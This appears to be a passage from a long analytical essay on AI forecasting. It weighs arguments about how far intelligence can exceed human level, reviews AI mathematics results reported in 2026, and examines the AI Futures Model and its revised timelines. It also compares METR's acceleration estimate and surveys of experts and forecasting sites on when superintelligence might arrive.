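Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find, which also weakens the feedback loop in AI research. In medicine, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that one component that improves slowly can hold back a whole system, and that physics limits how small and efficient chips can become.

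His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than hardware. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. Thompson and colleagues found in 2022 that exponential growth in hardware produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

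The Hex results weaken this last point for games. If "linear gains" means a steady rise in Elo, the odds of winning grew exponentially. The point still holds for weather, where the natural unit is days of useful prediction.

Thorstad's reasons are more about how fast AI can improve than how far. An AI that doubled some measure of its ability every two years would improve 10,000-fold in 27 years without any explosion. He acknowledges that his reasons don't show the hypothesis to be physically impossible. They do mean that a forecaster who predicts a very large gap within a few years has to argue for it rather than assume that growth will continue.

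### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to provide such an argument in *The Singularity* (2010), which refines Good's idea that machines will design better machines. His key premise, the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 97 generations are enough for a factor of 10,000. But if each gain is only half as large as the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5%), the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

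Chalmers accepted that the thesis could fail if intelligence has a limit or returns diminish. In its favour, he pointed out that small differences between people seem to have large effects on what they design. Alan Turing's brain was not very different from the average, but he helped to invent the computer.

This is some evidence for increasing returns near the human level, but not about returns at the 50th generation. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. The Global Priorities Institute reports that he makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, saying that many of Bostrom's examples describe AI improving rapidly without giving evidence that it will.

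Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. *The Singularity: A Reply* presents Chalmers's original article as a case for taking the possibility seriously. The argument supports that well, but it doesn't support any particular multiple of human capability.

### Problems that stay hard

For some tasks, mathematicians have proved a limit on performance, so we don't need to guess how much room for improvement remains. One example is finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The best previous method that didn't rely on chance took time proportional to the number of links, multiplied by a factor that is below 5 for any network that could ever exist. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three computer scientists published a method without this extra factor. They said that AI had generated the main ideas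 entirely. Any method has to read the cost of every link, so a superintelligence could improve on the new method only by a constant factor.

Other ceilings are less certain than researchers believed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. According to the hypothesis, the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers based many other claims about hard problems on this hypothesis. In October 2026, AI at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that the company's model found the core algorithm with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output, roughly 100 books' worth of text.

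The refutation has not made such problems easier to solve in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

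In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern argues that hard problems would not keep AI weak. An AI can use more computing power than a person, and small advantages in intelligence can have large effects. People differ little in reaction time or in how many digits they can remember, but differences in ability matter a great deal in science and business. An AI also seldom needs a perfect answer. A delivery company can use a route that is 1% longer than the shortest, and standard software finds such routes for thousands of stops.

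This is a good reply to the claim that hard problems would prevent superintelligence, but it also shows how little room for improvement some tasks have. If a company's routes are within 1% of the shortest possible, even a perfect planner can't shorten them by more than 1%.

Approximation has limits too. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture implies that for a family of problems, doing even slightly better than today's standard approximation methods is as hard as finding the exact answer. These results are about worst cases, though, and everyday cases are often much easier.

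Weather is hard to predict because the atmosphere is chaotic. A small error in today's measurements grows until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every day and a half, measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by 1.5 × log₂(10) ≈ 5 days. Very small errors grow faster, so many meteorologists expect a limit of about two weeks for day-to-day weather. A more intelligent forecaster could use the data better but couldn't make up for missing measurements.

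The table shows how much a 10,000-fold increase in resources would achieve for several tasks. The weather figure is an upper limit because it leaves out the faster growth of very small errors.

| Task | 10,000 times more | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cheapest network | Computing | A network 10,000 times larger |
| Playing Hex, before perfect play | Training compute | 2,000 Elo points |
| Predicting the next word | Training compute | 37% less error |
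| Forecasting the weather | Accuracy of measurement | 20 days |
| Trying every combination | Computing | 13 more yes-or-no choices |

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics, like games, has clear rules and a reliable way to check results. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a computer then verifies every step. In 2026, AI used this kind of checking to go beyond what people had achieved in more than a century of trying.

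In September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The problem was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The prize question, Quanta Magazine explains, is what can happen when the outside forces on the fluid are smooth. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, so the result may show the ability of a large collective rather than of a single mind.

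On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers in almost the same way as the determinant, which computers can calculate efficiently. Aaronson explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent of an n×n grid must grow faster than any fixed power of n. This limit applies to any AI that calculates the permanent using these operations, however intelligent it is.

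The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic reported that in August Claude raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof, found with Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

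These results show ability above anything people had demonstrated, but it is hard to say how far above, because nobody knows how long people would have needed to get them. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still checking it. If it is correct, one person proved the hypothesis at about the same time.

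According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge also contributed by steering the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The 3-SAT algorithm is better evidence of what AI can do alone, because Claude found it without human input.

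It is also unclear whether AI is ahead in understanding or only in discovery. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, called part of OpenAI's proof "alien craziness". But Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have made sense of an earlier AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. If they eventually do the same for the other two proofs, the gap will look more like that between a great mathematician and a good one than that between a person and a goldfish.

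### Fields where nobody can check quickly

Checking an AI's output quickly helps to train the AI, and it also lets people trust the output. Nobody would have accepted 17 million lines of reasoning about economic policy, because no program can verify such reasoning.

Williams raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. METR's finding that AI lags at tasks requiring judgement gives this some support, though AI is improving at those tasks too.

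Fields without quick checks limit AI in different ways. In medicine, clinical trials take years, so an AI might have far better ideas than any researcher and still learn slowly which of them work. In politics, people often disagree about what counts as success, so even a large advantage would be hard to demonstrate. Chip design and much of engineering are closer to mathematics, because simulations can test many ideas quickly. If AI does become far better than people, we should expect to see it first in fields where ideas can be tested this way, and the mathematical results are weak evidence about fields like medicine and politics.

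### A lower bound without an upper one

The evidence gives a lower bound on the gap between AI and the best humans in only a few fields. In Go, machines are rated well over 1,000 Elo points above the best people. In mathematics, AI has gone beyond everything people had published on several famous problems, but nobody can say by how much. No comparable measurement yet shows AI exceeding the best humans at work that depends on judgement.

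There is no useful upper limit on intelligence in general, because the physical limits on computation are too high to exclude even Kurzweil's factor of a billion. Firm ceilings exist only for particular tasks, and some are low. A superintelligence could shorten a good delivery route by only 1% and extend a weather forecast by only days, but beat the best human Go player at odds of 10,000 to 1. Any average over such tasks would depend mostly on which ones the forecaster included.

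## How does the most detailed model turn these premises into dates?

The AI Futures Model is a computer simulation that combines growing inputs, a feedback loop in AI research and room above the human level, and calculates dates from them. The AI Futures Project released it in December 2025 to replace the models behind *AI 2027*, and has revised it since. It estimates when AI will reach four milestones:

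- **Automated Coder (AC).** The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
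- **Superintelligence (ASI).** AI exceeds the best humans by some multiple of the gap between them and the median professional.

The model has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Each forecaster gives a range of plausible values for the uncertain ones, and the program runs many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. If 30% of the simulations reach AC before 2028, the model's probability of AC before 2028 is 30%.

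### From computing power to automated coding

The simulation starts with forecasts of how much hardware and how many staff the leading company will have. It divides the hardware in fixed shares among training, experiments and AI coders. It then multiplies the training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, its main measure of capability.

In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve levels off at 105%, so AI reaches full automation at some finite level of capability. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always do some coding tasks better, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

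The tasks that people still do limit total output, because the default elasticity of substitution between coding tasks is only about a third. If AI could do half the tasks almost instantly and the human coders all moved to the remaining tasks, coding output would rise 2.8-fold. If AI could do 90% of them, it would rise about 32-fold. The model then takes roughly the square root of this increase, because coders who work in parallel get in each other's way, so a 32-fold increase counts as less than sixfold.

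Coders also need computing power for their experiments. The model combines coding labour and computing power with an elasticity of about 0.87, so even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only by a finite factor. The group's 90% interval for that factor runs from 2, which would double the pace of research, to 201, which would let researchers make more than three years' progress in a week. These estimates come from asking how research would change under conditions that no company has tried, such as unlimited coders or ten times the compute.

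### Research taste and the step beyond people

A company that can run many experiments also has to choose good ones. The model measures this skill, called research taste, in standard deviations above the median human researcher. In the model, AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The company's average taste therefore improves slowly at first, then quickly once AI has better taste than everyone on staff.

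In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. This effort raises software efficiency according to the growth equation that economists use for research in general, in which ideas get harder to find. Higher efficiency increases effective compute, which improves both coding and taste, and these improvements raise research effort again.

Better taste alone can produce runaway progress. If each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, then with everything else fixed

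growth rate of software efficiency ∝ S^(m−β)

where S is software efficiency. Progress accelerates if m is above β. With the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the model's main authors, originally chose, this happened in 38% of the simulations. Many of the others also reached superintelligence, just more slowly, and the median simulation took five years to get there from AC.

The model extends beyond the human range by assuming that each further step as large as the gap between the median and the best researchers multiplies taste by the same factor, originally 3.7. A survey of 12 people suggested that taste grows roughly exponentially between the median and the top of the profession, but no survey can test whether that pattern continues beyond the top. The model slows the growth of taste as it approaches an upper limit, which is also a guess.

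To get from SAR to TED-AI, the forecasters must decide how much further AI has to improve, measured in gaps between the median and best human. This assumes that an AI that excels at AI research needs only more of the same progress to excel at law, management and medicine.

| Part of the model | Available evidence | What the forecasters have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and staff | Growth so far | Growth in later years |
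| Coding | Time horizons, staff surveys, revenue | The level at which AI can do all of it |
| Experiments | Researchers' estimates of hypothetical changes | The effect of unlimited coding labour |
| Research taste | A small survey and early tests | How quickly AI's taste improves, and its value beyond the human range |
| From SAR to ASI | No direct observations | The number of gaps to cross and the upper limits |

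Some of these judgements are becoming testable. In August 2026, Lifland raised the rate at which AI gains research taste by about 10% because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. That month, the group also added the time needed to train new models to its forecast, since a better algorithm improves an AI only after training. This made very fast progress after AC less likely in the forecast.

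### A date from three numbers

To date the Automated Coder (AC), the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute AC requires. The original version based this estimate on METR's time horizons, which requires a forecaster to decide how long a horizon AC needs. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his answer from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone brings AC forward by about six months.

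The shape of the horizon trend matters even more. Kwa found that changing one parameter, which determines whether successive doublings get easier, could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other ways to estimate the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the ECI. They prefer the other, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

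They illustrate the uplift method with a calculation that needs only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

At five months each, these take about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

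The present uplift of 2 is a compromise between conflicting evidence. METR's later trial data suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because developers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for research labour as a whole, which would imply a higher figure for coding.

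For the doubling time, Kokotajlo started with Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, therefore doubled about every two months. Part of the rise came from one unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. Kokotajlo nevertheless used five months, in part because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower.

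Changing one input at a time shows how much the date depends on it:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 10 months | Early 2030 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The last row uses the full model's median uplift at AC. The simple calculation uses 20 because AI can do coding tasks less efficiently than people do, a factor the full model leaves out.

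This spread is much narrower than the 21 years that the horizon parameter produced, so the change of method was an improvement. But the calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant until AC. If the remaining coding tasks are the hardest to automate, uplift could level off well before it reaches 20. The full model instead assumes that growth speeds up as AC approaches.

In August the three authors published these forecasts for AC, assuming that nobody slows development down:

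| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors adjusted these dates by hand. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moved AC later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data, but shortened the time from AC to superintelligence because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware production. These adjustments are sensible, but they mean the final dates are based partly on intuition.

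Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, revenue and uplift all gave him similar dates for AC, and said he had guessed the parameters before seeing the results. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but the three methods feed into the same model and rely on the same person's guesses. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple calculation before setting his uplift parameters.

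### A model with eight parameters

Kwa built a much simpler model to see which conclusions depend on the complicated one. It has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons or treat research taste as a separate skill. AI never automates all of AI research in his model, and the tasks left to people limit the pace, as in Amdahl's law.

Even so, AI does more than 99% of AI research by about 2032 in the median simulation. In most simulations, by 2035 AI software is between 1,000 and 10 million times more efficient, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher. These forecasts quantify efficiency and research output, but not how intelligent an AI would be.

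The result suggests that early dates don't require the more speculative parts of the AI Futures Model. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. However, he calls his inputs "basically educated guesses" and took several of them from other AI forecasting models, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. He also doubts that anyone can test his model on earlier data. AI automated very little AI research before 2025, so data from before then contain little of the effect he is modeling.

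### titotal's critique of the 2025 model

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 with two earlier models of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to AC but somewhat more demanding. One extrapolated time horizons. The other estimated when AI would reach top scores on a benchmark of research tasks, then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. Their median dates were in 2027 and 2028.

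In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a detailed critique, mainly of a growth curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and that date hardly depends on where the curve starts.

Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today, the next doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. AI could do 20,000-hour tasks, or ten years of work, after 35 months. If it could do only one-second tasks today, it would reach that point after 42 months. A 3,600-fold difference in present ability would therefore change the date by only seven months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the same difference would delay the date by more than four years.

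titotal also found little empirical support for the accelerating curve. One can argue that an AI able to manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, but the data didn't establish this. In addition, parts of the published code did not do what the accompanying text described, so a reader who accepted the text could still get a different forecast from the program.

Lifland replied that the criticisms were not strong enough to overturn the main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first he thought they wouldn't move the group's overall median much, but he later added that they plausibly would. He apologised for updating the forecast on the website without announcing it. The group said its forecast was still, "unfortunately", the best in the world and challenged others to produce a better one.

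The critique undermined the claim that detailed modelling supported the earlier dates, though the reply is right that a faulty model doesn't rule out 2027. Lifland had already put his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than either model's, because he suspected the models were missing something. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 because of the corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

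The replacement model of December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The group kept the accelerating curve as an option, and with that curve, Kwa's parameter can move the date of AC by two decades. The switch to uplift in August 2026 made the forecast depend much less on the curve.

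### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The table shows the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland published, with TED-AI as the definition of AGI. The coding milestone is a superhuman coder in the April 2025 forecast and AC in forecasts from January 2026 onward. A dash means they gave no comparable date.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, coding | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, coding | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
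| April 2025 | – | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | End of 2029 | – | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | 2030 | – | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | Early 2032 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | – | January 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | 2027 or sooner | 35–65% before 2028 | 2027 or sooner | 35–65% before 2028 |

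The coding dates in the last row follow from the group's forecast that a SAR will likely arrive in 2027, because a SAR must also be able to do all the coding. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because until August 2026 the group had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Since then it has assumed that nobody slows AI down.

Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the group kept the earlier year partly because changing the story would have been annoying, and suggests reading the scenario as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like".

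### Scoring *AI 2027* against events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its figures with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that the quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace overall, and found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. By July the estimate of the pace was about 75%, and in August the range was 70–90%.

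The average depends on how one groups the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo's February figure was 65% when they averaged over categories and 75% when they averaged over individual predictions, a method they thought was a worse guide. The median prediction was at 84%. The August assessment also left out some older predictions, so part of the rise from February's 65% may come from that omission.

Progress varied widely between components. In February, the leading company's revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, though it later overtook the prediction. AI's speed-up of research was at only 17% of the predicted level, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. The authors judged that this had not happened, but that Chinese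 models were about as far behind as predicted.

Making predictions that could fail and publishing the results deserves credit, and a pace of 65–90% is a good result for a scenario that many readers dismissed as fiction. But that figure is based mostly on benchmarks, data centres and revenue. The later part of the scenario, in which AI takes over research and soon becomes superintelligent, depends on the component with the lowest score.

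### The November 2026 update

Nine months after the 17% figure, the AI Futures Project concluded that AI was speeding up research ahead of the scenario's timeline. It based this mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had raised the overall pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level.

To compare this with *AI 2027*, they reproduced the scenario in their current model. In that reproduction, the pace reaches 1.7 times the historical level in about April 2027, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports. If METR is right, actual progress is five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

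The result was also unlikely under their own model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had assigned a probability of under 4% to an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. All the authors now expect SAR in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They used several methods to date SAR:

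| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's reported automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

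The earliest date comes from the full model. The forecasters kept their old parameter ranges and discarded every simulation that didn't show the acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 that METR's report implied. In the median remaining simulation, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and further automation soon makes its taste better than that of the best human researchers. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than is typical of the simulations that match only the November figure.

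Discarding simulations is a standard way to add new evidence to a model, but it works badly when that evidence was very unlikely under the model. At most 4% of Kokotajlo's original simulations could have passed the test. Those that passed combine unusual parameter values, and if the model leaves out the true cause of the acceleration, their predictions for 2027 may be wrong even though they match the November evidence. The authors investigated what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions.

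The extrapolations in the other rows don't have this problem, but they depend on a recent trend continuing, and several rely on reports from Anthropic or its staff. Their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent methods would be.

### Healthy updating or a weak model?

In January 2026, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was January 2035. Ten months later, he and his co-authors thought AGI might well arrive before 2028. The shift could be an honest response to new evidence, or a sign that the model never constrained the date much.

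One reason to see the group's revisions as healthy updating is that its forecasters were very uncertain. Lifland's August forecast for AC had a 10% chance of a date before June 2027 and a 10% chance of one after October 2070. Someone that uncertain should revise their forecast substantially in response to strong evidence. The group also moved its dates both earlier and later, and published its reasons, including some that embarrassed it.

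If a forecaster gives SAR in 2027 a 10% chance, the odds are 1 to 9. To reach even odds, they need evidence that is nine times as likely if SAR is coming in 2027 as if it isn't. A confirmed acceleration of 1.7 might be that strong, but an estimate of 1.7 is weaker evidence because METR could have reported the same figure even if the true acceleration were much smaller.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He suspects that many people are correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. Past revisions give this some support. Lifland's published median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. The group's dates then moved later throughout 2025 and earlier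 throughout 2026. If forecasts already reflect all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Long runs in one direction suggest that each revision was too small, although a few revisions can't prove it.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have been steadier than the recent changes suggest. His median has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since November 2020, when he dropped an estimate of about 2050. The AI Futures Model had little influence on that record because it didn't exist for the first five years.

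The figure of under 4% is the best evidence for the less flattering reading. Suppose that in August we were 80% confident in the model and thought an acceleration this large had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. Observing the acceleration would then lower our confidence to about 35%, because (0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.35. But we haven't observed the acceleration directly, so a reader who still trusts the model could instead conclude that METR's estimate is too high.

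The revisions look like good practice by the forecasters but a poor result for the model. The model makes their assumptions visible and shows which ones matter, which is an advantage over an unexplained date. But its dates have moved by years when the forecasters changed a few judgements, and it did not predict the most important measurement of 2026. Its forecast of SAR in 2027 therefore deserves about as much weight as the forecasters' informed judgement, and less than a forecast from a tested model would.

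### How much depends on one redacted report

Outsiders can check the claim that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, because METR published the curve. They have much less evidence for the claim that AI caused about 80% of the increase, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. The 1.7 estimate depends on both claims. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be a factor of between 1.24 and 2.6. The bottom of that range is close to the 1.2 that the AI Futures Project had used for May.

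Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments may explain much of the increase. METR ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, but not in its experimental compute. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Greenblatt implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive.

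He also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers nearly seven times faster, the figure he had earlier used to explain METR's result. If research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a sevenfold speed-up is equivalent to having 49 times the staff. Losing its AI models would then slow Anthropic's research as much as losing about 98% of its researchers. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what share of their colleagues they would give up to keep the newest models instead of using GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40%. By the same reasoning, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 10–12% faster.

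OpenAI's question compares new models with an older one rather than with no AI, so 1.3 is too low for AI's total effect, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher. Still, multiplying his 1.24 for experimental compute by 1.12 for labour gives about 1.4, which is also METR's estimate of the acceleration when it includes other developers' models. The published evidence doesn't rule out this more modest account, in which AI accounts for less than half of the increase.

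METR's report, even if entirely correct, covers only AI research. Tadepalli points out that people who expect superintelligence much later usually think the difficult stage comes after SAR, when AI has to master fields where data are scarce and success is hard to judge. The model treats that stage as a continuation of the same progress, and METR's report contains no evidence about it. The forecast of SAR in 2027 therefore has considerably better support than the 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the end of that year.

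## What do experts and forecasting groups predict, and how accurate have they been?

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people and one model. Surveys and forecasting websites collect the judgement of hundreds or thousands of people, but most of their questions are about human-level AI and only a few about superintelligence.

### From human level to far above it

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered, 15% of those invited. The paper's term for human-level AI is "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

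AI Impacts asked roughly 280 respondents to assume that such AI exists and estimate the chance that AI "vastly better" than humans would follow. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within 30 years. A system could qualify by being vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so one that only matched human ability at a tiny fraction of the price would count.

A smooth curve through the two answers gives a median gap of about 20 years between human-level AI and vastly better AI. The median date for human-level AI was 2047, so this very roughly implies vastly better AI in the late 2060s.

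Forecasts of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence have hardly changed. The median probability that superintelligence would follow within two years was 10% in both 2016 and 2022, and the median for 30 years rose from 50% to 60%. But the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047 over seven years. Those years may have produced no evidence about what follows human-level AI, or respondents may have chosen round numbers without much calculation. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported similar medians from an older poll, 10% within two years and 75% within 30.

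Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much shorter gap. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI would arrive. The median forecast was 42 months in November 2024, 33 months in October 2025 and 28 months in 2026. The 2026 figure came from 357 forecasters, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 8 months to almost ten years. Barnett (2020) asked a companion question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, about a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions. The median there was 22 months, with an even wider spread.

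Metaculus measures the time to superintelligence from "weak AGI", a modest milestone that requires passing a short list of tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. In the 2026 figures, the median date for weak AGI was September 2027. Adding the median gap of 28 months gives January 2030, but medians can't simply be added when both forecasts allow for long delays. A rough calculation that treats the two forecasts as independent puts the median for superintelligence at about 2032.

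The researchers' gap of 20 years is more than eight times the forecasters' 28 months, even though the forecasters start counting from an easier milestone. Some of the difference may arise because the two groups answered three years apart, and "vastly better" may be a stricter standard than "superintelligent". But informed people still disagree about the gap by a large factor, and there is no past case to check their estimates against.

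### All tasks or all occupations

Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation.

| Question | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
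| All occupations | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

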